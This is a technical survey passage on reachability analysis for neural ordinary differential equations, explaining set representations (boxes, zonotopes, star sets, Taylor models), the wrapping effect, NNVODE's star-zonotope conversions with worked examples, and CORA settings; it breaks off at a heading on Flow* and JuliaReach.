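# Reachability tools and benchmarks for neural ordinary differential equations since NNVODE

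## Neural ODEs, reachable sets and the shapes used to enclose them

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model whose state changes continuously over time, at a rate that a neural network computes from the state itself. The input is the starting state, and the output is the state after the model has followed the differential equation for some length of time. An ordinary network instead passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The design dates from 2018, and its early selling points were lower memory use and the ability to handle data sampled at irregular times. Engineers have since put neural ODEs into controllers for physical systems and into classifiers that feed automated decisions, where people want proofs of what the model can and cannot do.

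Reachability analysis starts from a set of inputs, such as every reading a faulty sensor might give or every slight alteration of an image, and computes a set that contains every output the model can produce from them. If the computed set contains no bad output, this proves that the model cannot produce one from those inputs. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues presented NNVODE, to their knowledge the first tool to do this with deterministic guarantees for networks that mix continuous and ordinary layers. Several other tools now do the same, using different shapes to enclose the outputs.

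### The model and its two uses

Mathematically the model is an initial value problem, which means a differential equation together with a starting point:

ż = g(z), z(0) = z₀

Here ż is the rate of change of the state z, and g is a neural network. In NNVODE's setting, g chains several fully connected layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies an activation function σ, so it computes σ(Wz + b). Manzanas Lopez and colleagues assume that g is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Every starting point then has exactly one trajectory, and two trajectories never cross. Because of this, the model can't learn some functions a modeller might want. Augmented neural ODEs avoid this limit by adding extra coordinates to the state, and some of the benchmark models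 include these coordinates.

People use neural ODEs in two ways. The first is to replace a run of similar layers inside a larger network. The designer fixes the integration time T before training, usually at 1, and only the final state z(T) matters because it is all the next layer receives. The second is to model a system that changes over time, such as a pole on a moving cart or the gap between two cars. The user then chooses T, and every state from time 0 to T matters, because a car at a safe distance after five seconds could have hit something after three.

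### Reachable sets and flowpipes

Write Φ(t, u) for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at u. For a set X of starting points, the reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { Φ(t, u) : u ∈ X }

A flowpipe, or reachable tube, is a chain of sets that together enclose R(t) for every t from 0 to T. Analyzing a time-series model requires the flowpipe. Analyzing a fixed-depth layer requires only R(T), but the usual way to bound R(T) is to compute a flowpipe first.

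An ordinary numerical solver follows one starting point at a time and gives an approximate answer, so it cannot guarantee an enclosure of the reachable set. Verified integration computes guaranteed bounds that account for discretisation and rounding errors. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes the classic scheme, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s. The scheme divides time into short steps of length h. For each step, it finds a coarse set Û that contains every trajectory throughout the step. It then uses Û to bound the error of a Taylor expansion, which gives a much tighter set at the end of the step. The next step starts from that tighter set. Together, the coarse sets form a flowpipe.

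In a one-neuron example, ż = −z, the starting interval U is [1, 1.1] and the step size h is 0.1. The iteration for Û starts with Û = U and repeatedly replaces it with U + [0, h]·g(Û) until the new interval fits inside the old one. The first pass gives [0.89, 1.1] and the second gives the same interval, so no trajectory leaves it during the step. (The true range over the step is about 0.905 to 1.1.) For the end of the step, a first-order expansion is z − hz plus an error term, (h²/2)·Û. Evaluating this term by term in interval arithmetic gives [0.894, 1.006], which is wider than the starting interval even though every solution is decaying and the true set has shrunk to about [0.905, 0.995].

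Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of z as unrelated numbers, which Neher and colleagues call the dependency problem. Collecting the terms into 0.9z before substituting the interval avoids the problem here and gives [0.904, 0.996]. When the right-hand side is a trained network, there is no such easy rearrangement.

### Why the tools are sound but incomplete

An over-approximation is a computed set that contains the reachable set and possibly other points. The less it exceeds the reachable set, the tighter it is. A method is sound if the computed set contains the model's output for every input in X. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call a method complete if, in addition, every point in the computed set is the output of some input in X. A method that is both sound and complete would return the reachable set exactly.

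NNVODE and the other deterministic tools are sound but incomplete. A nonlinear neural ODE rarely has a closed-form solution, so a tool has to bound it, and each bound includes some points that no trajectory visits. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), which presents a newer verifier of the same name, starts from the premise that exact computation is impossible. A few tools, including GoTube, offer a statistical guarantee instead. There is some small probability that a trajectory ends outside the set they report, so they are not sound in the sense used here.

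In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved how hard it is to decide whether a discretised trajectory of a five-dimensional piecewise-affine neural ODE enters a target region within a given number of steps. The problem is NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) if the number of steps is written in unary, and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable. The theorem applies to a splitting scheme with step size 1, which may not agree with the continuous flow. The question remains open for the flow itself.

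Incompleteness matters most when a check fails. Suppose the property is that every output must lie in a safe set S. If the computed set fits inside S, soundness guarantees that the property holds. If part of it lies outside S, that part may contain real outputs or only points the system never reaches, and the computed set alone is not enough to determine which.

TNODEV therefore has three verdicts. It returns SAFE when the enclosure passes. It returns FALSIFIED only when it finds a concrete counterexample by simulating the corners, the centre and some random points of the input set. Finding no counterexample does not prove safety, since an unsafe input may lie between the samples. If the enclosure fails as well, TNODEV splits the input set into smaller cells and tries again, and it returns UNKNOWN when its budget runs out. So when a benchmark table lists an instance as not verified, the tool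 did not determine whether the model is safe, and it may well be.

### Five ways to write down a set

Tightness depends heavily on the kind of shape a tool stores. Neural network verification repeatedly applies the same few operations to these shapes. The linear part of every layer is an affine map, x ↦ Wx + b. The ReLU activation requires intersection with a half-space, the set of points with aᵀx ≤ d, because it replaces negative numbers with zero and so behaves differently on the two sides of a flat boundary. Classification also requires this intersection, because the outputs that favour a given wrong label over the right one fill a half-space. The remaining operations are nonlinear maps, which include activations such as tanh and the flow of the differential equation.

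An **interval box** stores a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate:

{ x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i }

A **zonotope** stores a centre c and some generator vectors g₁, …, gₚ:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 }

Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, explains how to draw a zonotope by sweeping a point back and forth along the first generator to get a line segment, sweeping that segment along the second to get a parallelogram, and repeating this for the remaining generators. The result is always convex and symmetric about c. It also takes little memory for its complexity. For example, 20 generators in five dimensions can describe a body with 9,690 faces.

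A **polynomial zonotope** lets the coefficients multiply one another. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, use a form equivalent to

{ c + m₁(α)g₁ + … + mₕ(α)gₕ + β₁q₁ + … + βᵣqᵣ : all αₖ and βⱼ between −1 and 1 }

where each mᵢ is a monomial, a product of whole-number powers of the α's. The plain β terms are there for speed, and collect errors that are not worth tracking exactly. The points (α, α²) make a small example, an arc of a parabola. Converting that arc to a zonotope by the paper's rule gives the whole rectangle from −1 to 1 across and 0 to 1 up. This matters for neural ODEs because nonlinear dynamics bend sets, and a convex shape has to fill in the bend. The word "sparse" refers to storing only the monomials that occur. For a set with 20 coefficients and a degree limit of 10, an earlier format needed 30,045,015 generators where the sparse one can need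 a single generator.

A **star set** looks like a zonotope with freer rules for the coefficients. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the latest version of the toolbox that NNVODE extended, define it as

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

where Pα ≤ q is a list of linear inequalities, the predicate constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which each constraint bounds a single coefficient, as *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) puts it. Star sets need not be symmetric. Two perpendicular generators with α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 give a triangle, which no zonotope can match.

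A **Taylor model** is a polynomial p over a domain D, plus an interval I that bounds whatever the polynomial leaves out:

{ p(x) + r : x ∈ D, r ∈ I }

Neher and colleagues give the example of eˣ, which lies in 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112] for x between −ln 2 and ln 2. In reachability analysis, x stands for the initial state (and often time as well), so the enclosure records where each point started. Multiplying Taylor models can loosen the enclosure because all terms above second order go into the remainder in this example. Multiplying the model of eˣ by a second-order model of cos x gives 1 + x + [−0.295, 0.485].

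| Shape | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval box | Exact for shifts and scalings, not for rotations | Exact only if the boundary is parallel to an axis | Enclosure only |
| Zonotope | Exact | Not exact in general | Enclosure only |
| Polynomial zonotope | Exact | Not exact in general | Exact for polynomials if there are no β terms |
| Star set (linear constraints) | Exact | Exact | Enclosure only, except that several stars together can carry ReLU exactly |
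| Taylor model | Exact for the polynomial, not for the remainder interval | Not exact in general | Exact for polynomials up to the chosen order, apart from the remainder |

The star-set entries follow from short calculations. Under x ↦ Wx + b, the centre becomes Wc + b, each generator vᵢ becomes Wvᵢ, and the predicate doesn't change. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) proves this in a few lines. Substituting the star's formula for x into aᵀx ≤ d gives α₁(aᵀv₁) + … + αₘ(aᵀvₘ) ≤ d − aᵀc. This is a linear inequality in the coefficients, so the tool can cut the star with aᵀx ≤ d by adding a row to P. A zonotope can't include this constraint, because its coefficients can only range between −1 and 1. Zonotopes are symmetric, and cutting one usually leaves an asymmetric set, which isn't a zonotope.

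Because of this flexibility, numerical bounds take more computation for stars than for zonotopes. A zonotope's half-width in any coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of its generators' entries in that coordinate. For a star, each bound is an optimisation over the predicate constraints, so exact bounds take two linear programs per coordinate. According to *NNV* (2020), the NNV toolbox saves some of that work by first making quick estimates from the ranges of the coefficients alone.

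The literature can be a little confusing about what star sets can do, because some papers mean general stars and others mean convex ones. A table in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) lists general star sets, whose predicate may be any logical condition, as closed under quadratic maps, intersections and unions, but with no explicit formula for computing any of the three. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses only convex stars, and NNV's stars are also convex because their predicates are linear inequalities. This restriction makes it trivial to intersect a star with a half-space, but a single convex star cannot represent a nonconvex set exactly.

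None of the shapes in the table can be propagated through tanh exactly. With polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models, a tool replaces tanh with a polynomial and adds a bound on the error. With zonotopes, it usually uses a linear approximation instead. In Kühn's version, the derivative of the map at the centre transforms the generators, and the mean value theorem gives the size of a box that covers the approximation error. Adding the box is easy because its edges become extra generators.

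### The wrapping effect

Boxes lose tightness even when the dynamics are linear and every other error is zero. Moore's test case is the system ẋ = y, ẏ = −x, which is also a neural ODE with one linear layer. Every point circles the origin once in 2π units of time. Neher and colleagues start the system from the square with x between 0 and 0.1 and y between 1 and 1.1.

Suppose a tool that stores sets as upright boxes takes steps of length π/4. Each step turns the set by 45 degrees, so eight steps make a full circle. After each step, the tool has to draw an upright box around a tilted square. The new box is as wide as the square's diagonal, which is √2 times its side, so the area doubles. The tool then starts the next step from that larger box and treats all of it as reachable. This growth from repeatedly enclosing a set in a simpler shape is called the wrapping effect.

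| Steps | Angle turned | Side of the box | Area of the box | Area of the zonotope or star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.141 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90° | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 180° | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 360° | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.01 |

At time 2π, the true set is back where it began, but the box has grown 16-fold in side length and 256-fold in area. It now runs from −0.75 to 0.85 in x and from 0.25 to 1.85 in y. If the safety property requires y to exceed 0.5 at that time, the check fails, even though every real trajectory satisfies the property by a wide margin.

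A zonotope stores the same square as the centre (0.05, 1.05) with generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). One step turns the generators into about (0.035, −0.035) and (0.035, 0.035), which describe the tilted square exactly. After eight steps they are (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) again. A star set also represents each tilted square exactly, and its constraints never change. If a box is needed at the end, the tool can draw one around the final zonotope. The box's excess area cannot build up because the box is not used in another step.

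Taking smaller time steps, which usually reduces numerical error, makes the boxes grow more. A turn by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees multiplies the box's side length by cos θ + sin θ. Over one full circle, four steps of 90 degrees leave the box the same size, eight steps multiply its side length by 16, and sixteen steps multiply it by about 72. As the steps shrink further, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. The rotation itself does not enlarge the set being enclosed. Kühn points out that even stable systems can produce enclosures that grow exponentially.

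Zonotopes avoid the wrapping effect completely only while the dynamics are linear and the arithmetic is exact. Once g contains a tanh, every step adds an error box, and with it as many new generators as the state has coordinates. Each step therefore takes longer than the last, and the tool eventually has to merge some generators into a box, which brings back a little wrapping. Kühn's method merges mostly small generators. With it, the excess after n steps grows no faster than exp(c·n^(1/m)) for some constant c, where m is the number of blocks of generators the tool keeps, typically between 3 and 15. For m above 1 that is slower than exponential, and the computing time per step rises in proportion to m.

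## How NNVODE combines star sets and zonotopes

Star sets work well for ReLU layers, while zonotopes take less computation to propagate through a nonlinear differential equation. NNVODE therefore switches between them when a network contains both kinds of layer. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built it at Vanderbilt University in 2022 as an extension of NNV, a MATLAB toolbox. NNV already used star sets for ordinary networks, and it called CORA, a separate reachability toolbox, when a network controlled a physical system with nonlinear dynamics. NNVODE added an algorithm that accepts ODE blocks as layers, in any number and at any depth.

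### The class of models

A general neural ODE (GNODE) is a chain of N layers in any order. At least one is a neural ODE block, and any others are discrete layers, such as fully connected or convolutional ones. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with other tools for N = 1, where the model is a single ODE block. Of the 15 tools they surveyed, only NNVODE supports all GNODEs, though they think Verisig or JuliaReach could handle some with smooth activations after minor changes.

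Several designs that go by other names are GNODEs too. The extra coordinates of an augmented neural ODE start at zero. The step from x to (x, 0) is an affine map, so it counts as a discrete layer in front of the block. Input-layer augmentation replaces the zeros with values that a trained layer computes from x, and that is a discrete layer as well. A second-order neural ODE learns an acceleration, z̈ = f(z, ż). Writing v for ż turns this into

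ż = v, v̇ = f(z, v)

which is one ODE block with twice as many coordinates.

Control loops can also be written as GNODEs, with a little more work. A controller network reads the state x of a physical system (the plant) at regular intervals and outputs a control signal u, which stays constant until the next reading. If the plant is a neural ODE, one control period consists of the controller's layers followed by an ODE block. Unrolling the loop for 50 periods gives a GNODE with 50 copies of that pair. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't explain how the block receives x as well as u, but the controller's layers can carry x along, for instance as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the block can treat u as an extra coordinate with u̇ = 0. NNV has separate classes for control loops, so users don't have to do this by hand.

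Write fᵢ for the function that layer i computes and R₀ for the input set. The reachable sets are then

Rᵢ = { fᵢ(y) : y ∈ Rᵢ₋₁ } for i = 1, …, N

and the algorithm is a single loop that over-approximates them in order. At each layer it checks the type. For an ODE block it looks up the integration time and calls a routine for differential equations, and for anything else it calls a routine for discrete layers. If the computed set for one layer contains every real value, and the next routine misses nothing that this set can produce, the next computed set contains every real value too. So the whole chain is sound if each routine is. Looseness also carries over, because each layer has to process the spurious points it receives along with the real ones.

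| Layer | Shape | Methods in NNVODE |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear or ReLU | Star set | Exact or approximate |
| Fully connected, leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or saturating linear | Star set | Approximate |
| 2-D convolution, batch normalisation, max or average pooling | ImageStar | Exact or approximate |
| ODE block, linear | Star set | Matrix exponential ("direct") |
| ODE block, nonlinear | Zonotope or polynomial zonotope | CORA, with fixed or adaptive settings |

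### Discrete layers

The linear part of a layer maps a star exactly to another star, so only the activation is difficult. For each ReLU neuron, the tool finds bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on the neuron's input. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u ≤ 0, the output is zero, and the tool sets that neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. If l < 0 < u, the input's sign is uncertain, and the tool must choose between two methods described in NNV's *Star Set Reachability*.

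The exact method splits the star into two copies. One gets the constraint x ≥ 0 and keeps its values, while the other gets x ≤ 0 and has its entries for that neuron set to zero. The reachable set is the union of the two. A layer with n uncertain neurons can produce 2ⁿ stars, so 20 neurons could produce over a million. The tool uses linear programs to discard copies whose constraints contradict each other and can process the remaining copies in parallel.

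The approximate method keeps a single star. It introduces a new coefficient β for the neuron's output and ties it to the input with three inequalities:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x, β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of output against input, these three constraints form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU graph runs along two of its sides. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter. Good bounds on early neurons also keep the bounds on later ones tight. Each uncertain neuron adds one coefficient and three constraints.

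*Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks* describes a tool that stores a zonotope around each star and uses it to estimate a neuron's range quickly. If the estimate shows that the sign is certain, the tool can skip the linear programs that exact bounds need, which avoids many of them. The zonotope supplements the star, which keeps its own constraints.

For tanh and sigmoid, NNVODE has only an approximate method, which encloses the curve between straight lines.

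For convolutional layers, the tool uses ImageStars, which have the same formula as stars except that the centre and basis vectors are images, so pixels keep their positions. Because convolution is affine, the tool applies the filter and its bias to the centre image, applies the filter alone to each basis image, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Batch normalisation and average pooling are also affine in a trained network. Max pooling is not, because the largest pixel in a window can differ between inputs, so it needs splitting or relaxation, as ReLU does. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image can vary independently, the ImageStar starts with 784 basis images. Flattening it into an ordinary star for the next layer rearranges the numbers without losing information.

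For a purely discrete network, the exact method can prove the network either safe or unsafe, because if one of its stars intersects the unsafe set, a real input leads there. If the network contains a nonlinear ODE block, an intersection no longer proves that such an input exists, even if every discrete layer is analyzed exactly.

### Linear ODE blocks

If no layer inside an ODE block has a nonlinear activation, the layers collapse into one. For two layers, W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ equals W₂W₁z + W₂b₁ + b₂. A block with any number of linear layers therefore has the form ż = Az + k, where A is the product of the weight matrices and k collects the biases. Its solution at time T is

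z(T) = e^(AT) z(0) + ∫₀ᵀ e^(As) k ds

This is an affine map of the starting state, so a star passes through it exactly and keeps its predicate.

NNVODE uses the method from *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017), which avoids multiplying by a matrix exponential at every step. For a system with n coordinates, the method runs n + 1 ordinary simulations, one from the origin and one from the end of each unit vector. Every other trajectory is a weighted sum of these, so the simulations determine the star's new centre and basis vectors. The result is exact apart from numerical error in the simulations, which Bak and Duggirala say can often be made arbitrarily small in practice. They analysed systems with up to 10,914 coordinates.

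Keeping the predicate also makes it possible to recover counterexamples. If a linear program finds coefficients that put a point in the unsafe set, the same coefficients give that point's position at every earlier step, including the start.

The method computes the reachable set only at multiples of the time step h. Bak and Duggirala call this "simulation-equivalent". Their sets contain every state a fixed-step simulation could visit, and they call a system safe if no such simulation reaches the unsafe set. The guarantee does not cover states between steps. For example, if the earlier rotation ẋ = y, ẏ = −x starts at the single point (0, 1) and the step is π/2, the sampled states are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and x + y never exceeds 1 at any of them. Halfway through the first step, the trajectory passes through (0.707, 0.707), where x + y is 1.414. A check that x + y stays below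 1.2 would pass, although the system violates that bound.

This gap doesn't matter for a block that replaces a stack of layers, but it does for time-series models, including the linear spirals among the benchmarks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define the reachable set over an interval as the union over all times in it, but they describe no step that widens the stars to cover the times between steps. With short steps the gap is usually small. For a point on the unit circle in this example, a trajectory can cross a flat safety boundary between steps and go undetected, but only by at most 1 − cos(h/2), or about h²/8, which is roughly 0.0000125 for h = 0.01. A user who wants a proof would still have to add such a margin.

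NNV also has a "krylov" option for very large linear systems. It relies on work by Bak, Tran and Johnson, who compute only the parts of the matrix exponential needed to check safety. On a problem with enough structure, they analysed a system with a billion state variables.

### Nonlinear ODE blocks

NNVODE uses CORA to analyze blocks that contain tanh or sigmoid. CORA computes only over-approximations, according to the *CORA tutorial*. Activations inside the block must be smooth because CORA uses derivatives of the right-hand side g, but the discrete layers on either side can use ReLU.

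CORA's basic method replaces the nonlinear equation with a linear one for one short step at a time and bounds the difference. It picks a point z* near the middle of the current set and writes

g(z) = g(z*) + J(z − z*) + e

where J is the matrix of first derivatives at z* and e is the linearisation error. By Taylor's theorem, each entry of e is half a second-derivative term multiplied by squared distances from z*. For a single tanh, e is at most 0.385r² for points within a distance r of z*. A set that is half as wide therefore has a quarter of the error.

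The size of e depends on how far trajectories travel during the step, which depends on e. CORA therefore assumes a bound on e, computes a reachable set for the linear equation with that much uncertainty added, and then bounds the error over that set. If the computed bound is no larger than the assumed one, the assumed bound is valid. Otherwise, CORA repeats the process with a larger assumed bound.

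A one-dimensional example is the model ż = −tanh z with a starting interval of [0.4, 0.6] and a step of 0.1. Linearising at z* = 0.5 gives ż = −0.462 − 0.786(z − 0.5) + e. If the guess is |e| ≤ 0.01, the linear equation keeps every trajectory between 0.362 and 0.6 during the step, and so within 0.138 of z*. The second derivative of tanh has absolute value at most 0.765 on that range, so the error is at most half of 0.765 × 0.138², or about 0.0073. This is below 0.01, so the guess holds and the smaller bound is also valid.

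To advance the set, CORA multiplies the zonotope's generators by the matrix exponential of J and adds the effect of the error as a new generator. In the example, the set starts with centre 0.5 and one generator, 0.1. After the step, its centre is 0.4556 and its two generators are 0.0924 and 0.0007, which give the interval [0.3624, 0.5487]. The true range is [0.3636, 0.5482].

CORA also computes a set for the whole step. It encloses the sets at both ends in a convex shape and enlarges that shape to allow for trajectories that curve outwards in between. These sets form a flowpipe with no gaps in time, unlike the stars in the linear method.

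When the number of generators exceeds a limit, CORA merges some of them into a box. It usually chooses generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, because boxing them adds little over-approximation error.

With polynomial zonotopes, CORA keeps the second-order terms in the set and bounds only the higher-order terms, so the set can bend with the flow. NNVODE offers fixed and adaptive settings for both zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* describes how to choose settings automatically by analysing how the error depends on the step size and limiting how far a reduced zonotope can deviate from the original. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used fixed-step zonotopes for most of their nonlinear experiments because they were the fastest of the four options on a damped oscillator.

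### Turning a star into a zonotope and back

When a set leaves a ReLU layer and enters a nonlinear block, NNV has to convert it from a star to a zonotope. NNV's *Set Types* lists a method for this, getZono, which returns a "zonotope outer approximation". The documentation gives no formula, but there are two obvious constructions, both sound.

One is to compute a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate and treat the resulting box as a zonotope. This gives one generator per coordinate, however many coefficients the star had. The other keeps the star's basis vectors and looks only at the range of each coefficient, aᵢ ≤ αᵢ ≤ bᵢ. The centre moves to

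c + Σ ½(aᵢ + bᵢ)vᵢ

and the generators are ½(bᵢ − aᵢ)vᵢ. This preserves the directions in which the set extends, but CORA then starts with more generators. Neither construction always gives the smaller set.

The second construction keeps limits on a single coefficient, even asymmetric ones, because the centre can shift. Both constructions lose constraints that link two or more coefficients, except for what they imply about each coefficient's range. These include the triangle relaxation's constraints β ≥ x and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which connect a neuron's output to its input. A box also discards every relation between different coordinates of the state.

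Converting a zonotope back to a star is easy because every zonotope is already a star, and NNV's *Set Representations* lists a toStar method for this. The conversion does not recover the constraints that were discarded when the original star became a zonotope. Converting a polynomial zonotope to a single convex star also loses any nonconvexity.

*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) criticises NNV's combination of CORA and star sets for losing dependencies. This loss can build up in a control loop. The plant's state and the control signal are closely related because the controller computes the signal from the state. If the conversion treats them as independent, the analysis has to allow for a car that brakes gently when it is close to the car ahead and hard when it is far away. NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems* includes an example with 50 control steps. With a nonlinear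 plant, a run of that length converts between star sets and zonotopes and back 50 times.

Models whose ODE blocks are all linear avoid the conversion. The image classifiers that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested are of this kind, which helps explain how NNVODE could handle blocks with thousands of coordinates.

### An example by hand

Consider a small GNODE with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. As a star, the input set has its centre at the origin, basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The model has three layers:

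- a ReLU layer that outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(3 + x₁ + x₂)
- an ODE block with ż₁ = z₂ and ż₂ = −z₁, which runs for π/2 units of time
- an output layer that computes y = z₁ + 2z₂

The safety property is that y is always at least 0.5.

The second neuron's input lies between 1 and 5, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first neuron's input is α₁, which may have either sign. With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle relaxation introduces a variable β with β ≥ 0, β ≥ α₁ and β ≤ (α₁ + 1)/2. The star after the first layer consists of the points (β, 3 + α₁ + α₂), which form a quadrilateral with corners (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 5) and (1, 3).

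The exact method gives two stars. For α₁ ≥ 0, the star is the parallelogram with corners (0, 2), (0, 4), (1, 5) and (1, 3). For α₁ ≤ 0, the first coordinate is zero and the star is the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 4). The approximate star is the smallest convex set that contains both, so no single star can be tighter than the triangle relaxation here.

The ODE block turns the plane clockwise by 90 degrees and sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, −z₁). The approximate star becomes the set of points (3 + α₁ + α₂, −β), with the same constraints as before. The output layer then gives

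y = 3 + α₁ + α₂ − 2β

Two small linear programs minimise and maximise y under the constraints, giving 1 ≤ y ≤ 4, so the property holds. A direct calculation from the model confirms this range, because x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁) equals −|x₁| and so y = 3 + x₂ − |x₁|, which also runs from 1 to 4.

Suppose a user enters the same rotation as a nonlinear block, so that NNV has to convert the star first. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ range from −1 to 1, and β ranges from 0 to 1. Without the constraints between α₁ and β, the set becomes a rectangle that spans 0 to 1 horizontally and 1 to 5 vertically. Both constructions give this rectangle, which has an area of 4, compared with 2.5 for the quadrilateral. Even if CORA then made no error, the output range would be −1 ≤ y ≤ 5, and the check would fail.

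The value −1 comes from the corner (1, 1) of the rectangle, where the first neuron would have to output 1 on an input of −1. The upper end comes from the corner (0, 5), where that neuron would have to output 0 on an input of 1.

| Sets in the ReLU layer | Conversion before the block | Output range | Proves y ≥ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | None | 1 to 4 | Yes |
| Approximate star | None | 1 to 4 | Yes |
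| Approximate star | Either construction | −1 to 5 | No |
| Exact stars | Box around each star | 0 to 5 | No |
| Exact stars | Coefficient ranges | 1 to 4 | Yes |

The last two rows show that how the zonotope is constructed can determine the result. The parallelogram from the exact method has a separate limit on each coefficient, so it is already a zonotope, and conversion by coefficient ranges leaves it unchanged. Enclosing it in a box adds corners that the model can't reach. Exact splitting also requires running CORA twice instead of once, and with ten uncertain neurons it could require 1,024 runs.

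If the block were nonlinear, with ż₁ = tanh(z₂) and ż₂ = −tanh(z₁), CORA's linearisation error would add to this. The second coordinate of the rectangle runs from 1 to 5, so CORA would linearise tanh(z₂) near 3, where the curve is almost flat. At z₂ = 1, the linear approximation is too high by 0.21. The second-derivative bound on the error is much more pessimistic, at 1.28, because it combines the sharpest curvature in the range with the greatest distance from z*. An error of 1.28 in ż₁, sustained for π/2 units of time, could move the computed bound on z₁ by about 2.

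Most of the error comes from the width of the set rather than from movement during a step, so shorter time steps would reduce it only slightly. Dividing the input set into smaller cells works better because it narrows the sets that CORA has to linearise over, and the ReLU layer needs no relaxation in cells where x₁ doesn't change sign.

### NNV 2.0 and the current release

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi et al., 2023) added these methods to the main toolbox. NNV had used separate classes for different network types, and version 2.0 gave them a common class in which an ODE block is a layer like any other. It also read networks in the standard ONNX format and safety properties in VNNLIB. For discrete layers, it added "relaxed" star methods, which solve only some of the linear programs and use quick estimates for the rest. The user chooses what share to estimate, from 0% to 100%. NNV 2.0 still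 relied on CORA for nonlinear ODE blocks.

NNV 3.0 came out in 2026. The release summary lists support for video and graph networks, fairness checks, uncertain weights and probabilistic verification, but no new method for ODE blocks. Test coverage matters because a bug in any of these tools could invalidate its proofs. The summary reports that the project's 833 automated tests all pass and cover 48.6% of the code, with much higher coverage in the folders for network layers and sets.

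To analyse a nonlinear block today, a user writes the right-hand side g as a MATLAB function and wraps it in an object called NonLinearODE, along with the number of coordinates and the integration time. That object goes into an ODEblockLayer, which can sit anywhere in a network. A linear block uses LinearODE instead and takes the matrices directly. NNV's *Neural ODEs* walks through a five-dimensional example with these settings for CORA:

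| Setting | Value in the tutorial | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| timeStep | 0.05 | Length of each step in the analysis |
| taylorTerms | 4 (typically 4 to 6) | Number of terms in the series for the matrix exponential |
| zonotopeOrder | 20 (typically 20 to 50) | How many generators CORA keeps before it merges some |
| alg | 'lin' | Linearisation, as opposed to CORA's other algorithms |
| tensorOrder | 2 | Order of the derivatives that CORA uses to bound the linearisation error |

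In CORA's linearisation method, tensorOrder sets the order of the expansion of the nonlinear dynamics, although the tutorial attributes this to taylorTerms. The tutorial also describes zonotopeOrder as the maximum number of generators. CORA defines a zonotope's order as the number of generators divided by the number of coordinates, so a limit of 20 in five dimensions allows 100 generators.

The tutorial's run covers 10 seconds in 200 steps. If the set starts with five generators and gains five more per step, it reaches 100 generators after 19 steps, less than a second into the run, and CORA has to merge generators in every step after that. Raising the zonotope order limit to 50 would postpone this to step 49 but make steps slower. A shorter timeStep reduces the error in each step but requires more steps and more merging, so an intermediate value may give the tightest result.

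Control-system examples in NNV's documentation also set maxError to 0.001 for each coordinate. When the linearisation error exceeds this limit, CORA can split the set and continue with the pieces. Poor settings for a nonlinear block make the computation slower or the bounds looser, but the result is still sound if CORA finishes the run.

CORA produces one set for the end of each step and another for the whole step. Only the second covers the time between steps, so the choice matters for a safety check. The tutorial describes its results as the stars "at time step t", which could mean either set. The option name "ode45" can also mislead, because it is the name of MATLAB's standard numerical solver, which gives no guarantees. In the tutorial, "ode45" refers to CORA's sound over-approximation for nonlinear blocks, and "direct" refers to the matrix exponential for linear ones.

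## How the competing tools work

NNVODE relies on CORA for nonlinear ODE blocks, which linearises the equation at every time step. Flow* and JuliaReach instead enclose the solution in a polynomial plus an error interval. GoTube simulates many trajectories and estimates how far other trajectories could stray from them. TIRA builds a system of twice the dimension, and one trajectory of that system bounds every trajectory of the original. TNODEV uses the same method but splits the input set and tries again whenever the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

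### One Taylor-model step in Flow* and JuliaReach

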